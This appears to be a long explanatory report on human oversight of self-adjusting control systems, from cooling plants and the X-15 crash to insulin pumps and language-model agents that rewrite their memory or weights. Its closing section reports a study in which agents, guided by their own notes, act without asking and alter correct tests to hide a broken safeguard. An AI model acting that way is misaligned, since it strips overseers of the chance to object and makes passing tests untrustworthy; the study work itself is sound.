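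The first row comes from an announcement by Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learning controllers for data centres. The company explains that the power used by thousands of processors can go from idle to maximum within seconds, while ordinary cooling controllers take 3 to 5 minutes to respond. These controllers are too slow to keep up with the change in power, and no human operator could respond faster than they do.

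Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever the expense. If no reliable automatic response exists and the possible harm is unacceptable, the process should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, an operator may be able to gain time with a drilled response, but only after frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

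An update can also shorten the time to harm, as happened when the gain jumped to 141. An organisation that has decided its operators have enough time to intervene should check again whenever the system is allowed to act faster or more strongly.

### People as monitors

Bainbridge argues that a person asked to monitor an automated process has been given "an impossible task". A company automates a process because a machine controls it better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the machine is controlling it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, although the company installed the computer because it considered human judgement inadequate.

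Attention is another problem. Citing Mackworth's 1950 research, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a system made one harmful update a month and five operators shared the work around the clock, each operator would be on duty for one about every five months. Alarms are therefore needed to detect these updates, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

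Operators who only watch also lose the skill they need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice may make it swing back and forth. Operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Both are still worthwhile when the system learns, but manual practice teaches operators about the process, not the current decision rule, and a simulator may use an outdated one.

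Experiments on computer help for operators have given mixed results. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI system that identified the fault and suggested a procedure. The AI system reduced perceived workload and made people more aware of the state of the plant. In an earlier experiment that they cite, 32 graduate students chose procedures for faults in a nuclear power plant, and a support system reduced both errors and decision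 time by 25 percent. These aids help people who already know that something is wrong, so the results are not evidence that people will notice a slow change in a rule when no alarm has sounded.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant served 159 students, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but they still doubted its effect. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used their feedback to change the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few to show how common such doubt is, but an organisation can easily prevent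 it by telling its monitors what happened after each report.

### Cooling systems that keep learning

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the best-known result for machine learning in cooling. At that stage the system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. The operators found that this took too much effort.

By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions it was unsure about and checked the best one against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked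 the action again. If the AI broke a safety limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

The improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Google had restricted the system to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The percentages are relative to the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the improvement.

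BCOOLER's trials were better controlled. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, tested it on a university's cooling plant and on a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER alternated daily with Trane's existing controller for about three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and stayed within the limits about as often as Trane's controller.

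BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data up to that day. In 5 percent of its decisions, it tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. People controlled this learning mainly through 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on what the sensors should read afterwards. The limits on actions were certain to hold, but the limits on readings were only as reliable as the latest model's predictions.

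The limits were difficult to write down because building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to define one mathematically. Some combinations of limits ruled out every possible action. Others were so tight that even the old controller broke them, and the developers worked with Trane to relax them.

BCOOLER could start only after the building's operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and the developers or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off by hand. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. Neither the automatic handover nor a manual shutdown repaired the model. The developers sometimes learned of a fault in the data only because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant, and they then had to trace the cause with Trane and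 the building managers.

Alternating the two controllers also tested the fallback for a full day every other day. A permanent installation would lose these tests unless its owner scheduled regular days under the old controller, which would also give operators some practice with it.

In July 2022, The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* reported that DeepMind's controls were still running in Google's data centres and that Google had begun offering a similar service to cloud customers. According to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, cooling and other overheads in its data centres used 9 percent as much energy as the computers did in 2025, but that figure reflects every efficiency measure, not only learned control.

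The evidence for lasting savings elsewhere is thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER's results as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator will save. In a more recent test at a working data centre, the system described in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) saved up to 4.09 percent compared with conventional control. It tests each candidate rule on a simulated copy of the plant, and experts verify the rule before use. The paper also cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024, largely because operators became more aware of its possible failures and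 lack of transparency.

Commercial use has still continued. Phaidra, a company founded by former Google engineers, reported in March 2026 that its learning controller had reduced temperature overshoots in liquid-cooled AI servers by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned ordinary controllers. The cloud company CoreWeave is installing it throughout its liquid-cooled data centres. The controller responds in under 10 seconds, so operators have to control it mainly through limits they set beforehand and a fallback that works without human action.

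## Two worked cases: adaptive flight control and insulin dosing

Flight control systems and insulin pumps can both kill people if their decision rules are wrong, and engineers have built versions of each that adjust their own rules in use. An aircraft may break up within seconds of an error. Insulin acts over hours, which gives people longer to notice a mistake, but they cannot remove a dose once the pump has delivered it.

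### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. Moving the tail surfaces by one degree turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but hardly at all in thin air, so a good controller needs a low gain near the ground and a high gain at the top of the flight. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically.

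NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the principle. The MH-96 tried to stay at the critical gain, where its control loop would just start to oscillate:

1. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable.
2. A circuit compared the size of this oscillation with a preset threshold.
3. Motors lowered the gain if the oscillation was above the threshold and raised it if the oscillation was below.

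Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The controller did not need an accurate model of the aircraft or measurements of airspeed or altitude, but it depended heavily on y.

*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, draws on NASA's flights to describe two ways the signal could mislead the controller. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter passes, so they could lower the gain when nothing was wrong. A very large command saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain climbed past the critical level. In both cases the pilot's decisions affected the data that the controller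 learned from.

For most of its life the system worked well. It flew 65 times and had two persistent failures, only one of which the pilot noticed. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components that had not affected performance, partly because the controller had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. That made the aircraft more reliable, but it also meant the pilot could not judge the health of the system from how the aircraft flew.

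The benefit to the pilots was smaller than the designers had hoped. In most phases of flight, pilots rated X-15-3 about the same as the two aircraft with ordinary controllers. They preferred it outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, when its controller's high gain damped out swings before the air became dense. Thompson and Welsh add that pilots tended to distrust the system at first and came to appreciate it with experience, though some distrusted it again after it behaved in a way they didn't expect.

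The MH-96 also used its gain to control the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. To save fuel, it switched them on when its average gain reached 90 percent and off when it fell to 60 percent. This shortcut was reasonable because a high gain normally meant thin air. During development, engineers found that a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to switch the rockets off at high altitude. NASA reports that the engineers filtered out the effect of such movements and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips. A longer drop in gain could still turn the rockets off.

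### The flight of November 15, 1967

On X-15-3's last flight, Major Michael Adams was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. One used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which had not operated on a high-altitude flight before. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of the main events, converted here to minutes and seconds after launch.

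| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the probe's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have switched off |
| 2:58 | Adams begins to steer with the manual rocket controls |
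| 3:32 | Adams says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The gain changer affected this sequence twice, in opposite directions. At first, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down. The aircraft flew acceptably in the atmosphere even at minimum gain, but on this flight the lower gains switched off the automatic rockets for nearly all the time it was above the atmosphere. No light or gauge showed Adams that the rockets were off. By chance, they had just come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally. Thompson and Welsh give this as one reason why he may not have recognised the problem.

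The aircraft was sideways to its path as it descended through 240,000 feet, and it began to spin. About ten seconds later, a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope cut off the yaw damping, again with no indication to the pilot. The gyroscope was working, but the circuit was triggered because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees a second.

During the spin, Adams's large commands and the aircraft's fast rotation masked the oscillation that normally held the gains down, so all the gains rose to the maximum. The aircraft recovered from the spin at about 120,000 feet and began to fall. The pitch gain should have dropped as the air thickened, but it did not, and the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. At that speed, a swing in one direction took about 0.8 seconds, so the surfaces would have completed about 11 full cycles in the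 17 seconds before the aircraft began to break up.

The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams could no longer control either. The motion overloaded the structure, and the aircraft broke apart at roughly 60,000 feet, killing Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*.

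### Disagreement about the cause

A short public account by NASA attributes the final oscillation to the adaptive controller. Few dispute this, but it does not explain why the aircraft entered a spin or establish whether the principle of adaptive control was to blame.

Thompson and Welsh, writing within three years of the accident, blamed several parts of the design. Faster actuators, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or a purely electrical control stick could each have prevented the final instability. They still held the adaptive feature partly responsible, because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. The system had done what its designers built it to do, but they had not considered this combination of events.

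Barshi and colleagues put more weight on organisation. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment that it didn't consider critical to flight, so a probe prone to arcing was allowed aboard. On the ground, data became erratic one minute into the flight, and one controller noticed unusually large movements of the pitch and roll actuators and reported that the pilot had a control problem. The flight controller kept telling Adams he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction.

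The pilot's part in the accident is harder to establish. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he mistook one for the other while steering by hand, and so turned the aircraft further off course. Barshi and colleagues also believe that he forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. But his workload was extremely high and his instruments were unreliable, and *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) treats oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface as part of the cause.

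Dydek and colleagues give a different account, based on a computer simulation. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading and dived, and its controller gains oscillated, much as had happened in the real flight. With a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure. They infer that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

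This goes beyond their evidence. Thompson and Welsh's records show noise that lowered the gains and disabled the rockets, and in Barshi and colleagues' timeline the disturbance ends before the spin. Neither source describes a lasting loss of most of a tail surface's effectiveness. The simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and it used a simple automatic controller in place of a pilot who might misread an instrument. The simulation is good evidence that newer methods can cope with one severe failure that the older method could not.

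The most useful fact for assigning roles is that Adams could intervene in the learning but had no way to see that he should. He could have overridden the automatic switching of the rockets, disengaged the MH-96 or reduced its gain by hand. The people on the ground had more information about the fault but could not operate the controls, and they did not tell Adams what they knew.

### Learning to fly a damaged aircraft

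NASA returned to online learning for a different purpose, to help pilots survive failures in flight. If a control surface jams, the pilot may have to learn within seconds to fly what is effectively a new aircraft. A controller that also learned might make survival depend less on skill and luck.

In 2006, NASA tested this on a modified F-15 fighter. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe an ordinary controller, with fixed gains, that tried to make the aircraft respond like an ideal model. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the real response differed from the model's. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule, which in outline is

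change in weight = −G × (error × input + damping) × 0.0125 s

G sets the speed of learning, and the damping term restrains the weights. The networks had only 23 weights between them, but the rule could change each weight 80 times a second. The engineers therefore limited the learning in advance:

- *Dead zones* covered errors up to 120 percent of those that engineers saw during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.
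- *Weight limits* capped how far the networks could depart from the original controller.
- *A floating limiter* checked the networks' commands. Small commands could change at full speed inside a window, and the window itself could move slowly. The networks could therefore build up a large correction for a jammed surface, but not make a large change suddenly. A command that stayed pressed against the window's edge, or crossed a fixed outer limit, disengaged the research system.

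The last of these mattered because the networks ran on a single experimental computer, while the aircraft's main flight controls had four redundant channels. A failure of that computer could otherwise have driven the control surfaces to their limits.

The people involved also had more control than Adams and his ground crew. Switching the system on with a failure selected could take as many as 14 actions, and the control room had to clear each selection and confirm it. The pilot had three ways to disengage the system. Before testing a failure, pilots disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls to check that the aircraft would not lurch. They flew further than usual from the other aircraft in formation in case it did.

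NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In one, it changed the movement of the *canards*, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, it froze the left *stabilator*, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft.

Two pilots then rated the aircraft's handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. They also rated, from 1 to 6, *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. The table shows some of their ratings for following a turning aircraft with the gunsight. The handling scores are for bringing the sight onto the target.

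| Simulated damage | Pilot | Handling, learning off | Handling, learning on | Oscillation, learning off | Oscillation, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards | A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Frozen stabilator | A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Frozen stabilator | B, in pitch | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Learning made the aircraft easier to point in all three cases, but with the frozen stabilator it also made oscillation more likely. In formation flight, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report generally better pitch response with learning, but also a tendency towards pilot-induced roll oscillation. Individual scores deserve little weight because there were only two pilots, who sometimes disagreed about the same failure.

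### When the pilot and the controller both adapt

Oscillation of this kind can arise even if the pilot and the controller would each do well alone. Suppose the aircraft is off target by an amount e. On each step the pilot removes a share a of the error and the controller removes a share b, and neither allows for the other:

next e = (1 − a − b) e

A pilot with a = 1.2, acting alone, overshoots slightly but reduces the error to a fifth of its size at each step. A controller with b = 0.9, acting alone, reduces it to a tenth. Together they multiply the error by −1.1, so the aircraft swings from side to side and each swing is 10 percent larger than the last. If the pilot corrects more gently, with a = 0.6, the factor becomes −0.5 and the swings die away. Real aircraft have delays and many motions at once, but pilot B's experience was consistent with this. He said the tendency to oscillate was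 absent when he made gentler corrections.

Ratings also changed during a test. While flying in formation with the frozen stabilator, pilot A found the aircraft more prone to oscillation at first, then noticeably better after about 30 seconds. The recorded weights changed substantially at about the same time. A pilot who judged the system on its first few seconds would have disengaged it just before it improved. But waiting might have been dangerous if the weights had been moving the wrong way, and the pilot couldn't tell from the feel of the controls whether they were.

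The pilots were also learning, because they flew the mild failures first for safety. That practice helped them compensate for the severe failures better than a pilot new to them could. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on the mild failures. The pilots also adapted to the frozen stabilator better than the engineers expected, so Bomben and colleagues suggest that preventing oscillation might matter more than removing the unwanted roll.

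The tests also weakened one of the main arguments for online learning, that it should handle damage nobody foresaw. The engineers had to tune the system extensively to make it work across the flight envelope, often by trial in the simulator, and Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the promise. Vigorous flying also generated misleading data, as it had with the X-15. Bomben and colleagues found that an abrupt but normal command, such as a full roll, produced errors that could push the weights towards a high gain and cause oscillation.

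NASA later redesigned the F-15's learning controller and obtained significantly better results. It then tried a simpler approach on an F/A-18. According to NASA test pilot James Less, the tests were intended to make aircraft safer after structural damage or control surface failure. The simplest of three versions adapted one parameter in pitch and one in roll. In ten research flights in 2011, NASA achieved improvements similar to those on the F-15 with a much less complex controller. The flights also exposed several harmful interactions between the pilot and the controller, and engineers identified fixes for them. A rule with two adjustable numbers is easier to watch and limit than one with 23, so a developer should have to show that the extra complexity brings a benefit.

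### Insulin pumps with fixed and learned settings

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the body over years, and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, within a day or so. Too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death within hours.

An ordinary pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin at programmed rates, and the patient adds a dose at meals. A typical formula for that dose is

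dose = carbohydrate / R + (glucose − target) / F

R is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and F is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. For a meal of 60 grams, with R = 10, F = 50, a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and a target of 100, the dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. The patient can accept, change or refuse it. If glucose is often low after lunch, the clinician might raise R to 12, which would lower the dose for the same meal to 7 units. The rule changes only when the clinician or a trained patient updates it.

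The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, sets its own doses. The patient or clinician enters the patient's body weight and no other dosing settings. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes the device decides how much insulin to give. Over the following days it adjusts both the background flow and the meal doses to the patient's results. At a meal, the patient does not count carbohydrates but announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether the amount is usual, more or less. The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. (The agency's later statement that it had authorised no adaptive AI device presumably did not cover dosing algorithms of this kind.)

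This moves authority away from the patient and clinician, who can choose among three glucose targets but cannot enter a background rate, a carbohydrate ratio or a dose. The manufacturer decides how the device learns and how strongly it may act. The patient does not approve individual doses, but can still stop the insulin, go back to another method or eat sugar to counter a dose.

The patient also controls much of the data the device learns from. If someone regularly eats a large lunch but announces it as "usual", the device may learn to give more insulin for a usual lunch, and the dose could be too high on a day when the person eats the usual amount. Announcing a meal that one doesn't eat, to get extra insulin, would also distort the data. Patients therefore need to know that an announcement affects future doses as well as the present one.

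The pivotal trial was the Bionic Pancreas Research Group's *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). It assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor, for 13 weeks. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

| | iLet | Usual treatment |
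|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe low blood glucose, events per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment for starting differences, the iLet group's result was 0.5 percentage points better, a worthwhile improvement. Patients in both groups spent about the same amount of time with very low glucose.

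The difference in severe events rests on very few cases. Over three months, the rates correspond to about ten events among the iLet users and three among the others. Because twice as many people used the iLet, 13 events would have split about nine to four if the treatments had been equally safe. The trial therefore gives little evidence of extra danger, but it cannot rule out a moderate increase. It also does not isolate the effect of learning, because the iLet differed from usual treatment in many other ways. A trial of that effect would compare the device with a version whose settings froze after the first few weeks.

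### Why slow learning suits insulin better

| | X-15-3 | F-15 tests | Ordinary pump | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Three gains | 23 network weights | Programmed rates and ratios | Background flow and meal doses |
| **How fast** | Continuously in flight | Up to 80 times a second | When someone edits them | Over days |
| **Who decides each action** | Pilot and controller together | Pilot and controller together | The patient, at meals | The device, after the patient announces meals |
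| **Who updates the rule** | The controller | The networks, within engineers' limits | Clinician or trained patient | The device, within the manufacturer's limits |
| **Who can stop the learning** | The pilot, without a warning that it had gone wrong | The pilot or an automatic limiter | Not needed | The patient, by giving up the device |
| **Can learning be separated from deciding?** | No | No | Yes | Partly, because announcements become data |

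A learning system has to adapt fast enough to keep up with changes in the conditions it responds to. Suppose each update removes 10 percent of the gap between the current setting and the right one. After n updates the remaining gap is 0.9ⁿ of the original, so closing 90 percent of it takes 22 updates. That takes just over a quarter of a second at 80 updates a second, and about three weeks at one update a day. A patient's needs often change slowly enough for daily updates to be useful, but an aircraft with a jammed tail surface would need to adapt much faster.

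The same arithmetic applies to bad data. The flight controller could learn almost all of an error from a quarter of a second of sensor noise, whereas the insulin system would need three weeks of wrongly announced lunches, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Lunch also happens every day, so one unusual meal is a small part of the evidence, but a damaged aircraft gives its controller data from a single violent event, and the pilot is changing that data at the same time.

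Limits are also easier to choose for insulin. A manufacturer can cap the doses and stop the flow when glucose is falling, and the usual harm from a cautious limit is some hours of high glucose. In flight control, a limit tight enough to prevent harmful corrections may also prevent the large correction needed to save a damaged aircraft. The F-15's floating limiter was a sensible compromise, but it sometimes disengaged the system during aggressive flying, so a pilot would have lost the networks' help in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre.

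Aircraft designers often have a good alternative to a controller that learns. Thompson and Welsh point out that fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and that engineers could schedule a few gain levels in advance if one level wasn't enough. Air density and speed change quickly but predictably. But nobody can predict how much insulin a particular child will need next month, so a person or a device has to keep learning it.

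Patients can't always use the time available to oversee an insulin pump, however. A sleeping patient can't respond to a falling glucose level unless an alarm wakes them or someone nearby. Illness can also raise insulin needs for several days, and a device that learns from those days may then give too much insulin when the patient recovers. The patient usually knows about the illness before the device detects it, so a learning pump should let them mark those days as abnormal, as the caretaker of the heated house could mark a week when the boiler broke down.

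## Language-model agents that change their own instructions or weights

A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or sending messages. Its actions depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training, and on the text the model reads before it responds. Unlike a learning insulin pump, which adjusts only numbers, the agent can therefore change its decision rule without changing its weights, by storing text that it will read again.

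*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

π_effective(a | s) = π_θ(a | s, m, L)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. On the right, θ stands for the weights, m for the agent's memory and L for a stored lesson. If a task fails because of a wrong date format, the agent can write a lesson about it and retrieve the lesson for similar tasks, which changes the probabilities without changing θ.

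Stored text takes three main forms. *Memories* are notes the agent writes about a user, a project or a past failure. People usually write *instruction files*, though agents can edit them. *Skills* are procedures the agent reuses in later runs. Claude Code loads its notes and main instruction files at the start of every session, but it loads a skill only when the user calls for it or the task seems to need it.

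Anthropic warns that Claude treats instruction files as context, not as enforced settings. The model can therefore fail to follow a line that says "ask before deleting anything". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, the user has to set up a check that runs outside the model.

### Learning in text and skills

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a method called ACE, in which an agent builds a playbook of short entries. The same model plays three roles:

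1. The *generator* attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The *reflector* examines the attempt and its result, such as whether the code ran, and extracts lessons.
3. The *curator* turns the lessons into new or corrected entries, which ordinary software merges into the playbook.

The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. The agent started with a playbook built from separate training tasks and updated it after attempting each test task. It had no access to the right answers, and its average score rose from 42.4 to 59.5 percent.

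ACE depends on good feedback. When the agent labelled financial documents without the right answers, learning during the test lowered its accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent. In an earlier method, the model rewrote its whole memory after each task. One rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, lower than with no memory. ACE changes separate entries partly to avoid this, and small changes are also easier for a supervisor to read and reverse.

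*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) adds a second level of learning. An agent uses a set of skills to study its attempts and write the text for later tasks, and the system improves those skills. Training was 13.6 times faster than with ACE and needed about a fifth as many trial runs. In the heated house, this would be like a controller that also revised its own formula for the weekly update. A supervisor who read only the agent's text would miss changes in how the agent learns.

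### Self-adapting language models

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to write material for updating their own weights. Their method, SEAL, works as follows when the model has to absorb a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of statements that follow from it.
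2. Software trains the model on the passage and the self-edit, which changes its weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. An outer loop reinforces the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write more like them.

The researchers ran two rounds of the outer loop on a model with seven billion weights, using 50 passages in each round. They then tested the model on new passages.

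| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's statements before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's statements after SEAL | 47.0% |

In a second test, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. After training with SEAL, 72.5 percent of its self-edits led to the right answer, compared with 20 percent before. The model made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts succeeded. The 72.5 percent is a share of attempts, although an opinion article in Mint implied that it was a share of puzzles. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, so the result is a poor guide to harder ones.

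The model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it made successive self-edits. Testing each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for a system that has to test thousands.

People kept most of the authority over updates in these experiments. They supplied the test questions, and the model could choose only training data and settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future model could write its own test questions, which would save labour. But the model would then be setting the test for its own updates, so someone else should supply at least some of the questions.

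### What developers have released

Widely available products already use stored text. GitHub, which hosts software projects, introduced memory for its Copilot agents as an optional preview in January 2026. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the new default in March. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and revises its memory. Developers can let the revisions take effect automatically or review them first.

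Developers also update the weights of some deployed models using data from their use. The programming company Cursor does this with Composer and with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. One version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

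| Product or method | What changes | Status in developers' documents | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's notes | Stored text | In use, on by default | The agent writes them, and the user can turn them off |
| Copilot Memory | Stored text | Public preview on all paid plans | The agent writes them, and users or project owners can delete them |
| Dreaming | Stored text | Research preview, May 2026 | The developer, who may choose automatic updates |
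| Composer and Tab | Weights | In use | Cursor |
| ACE and Meta Context Engineering | Stored text and skills | Research | The researchers |
| SEAL | Weights | Research | The researchers |

The Mint article's statement that a model's weights stay fixed after release is true of a single version, but Composer's users may be working with a different version later the same day. Cursor still runs the training and releases each version, whereas a model using SEAL writes its own training material.

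### Approving actions and approving notes

A programmer who approves every action a language-model agent takes may never see a stored note that shapes the agent's next hundred actions. Such a note can also weaken the programmer's control over the agent's actions.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "no need to check with me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave it a high-stakes task containing a problem it should have raised with the user. The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking in 100 programming scenarios.

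| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33% | 81% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11% | 49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14% | 15% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5% |

In one scenario, the agent had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned the configuration in all ten runs without memory, but applied it in all ten when it had a note from a deletion chore. The notes had similar effects in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, although the agents had written them during programming work.

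The user had waived confirmation for one small job, but the agent recorded a general permission in its notes. Liang and colleagues judged 93 percent of the notes to be broader than the instruction. The user also lost the chance to object, because confirmation depended on the model choosing to ask. A permission check outside the model would have stayed in place regardless of the note.

In another experiment, agents updated ten outdated software tests to match correct code and kept notes on how they did it. They then encountered correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82 percent of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3 percent of runs without memory. A reviewer who approves code because it passes its tests would probably approve the result.

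Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose these failures, so the percentages do not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Five of the six models also came from one company. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes but hid the broken safeguards in 96 percent of runs with notes, up from 36 percent.

### Why approvals wear out

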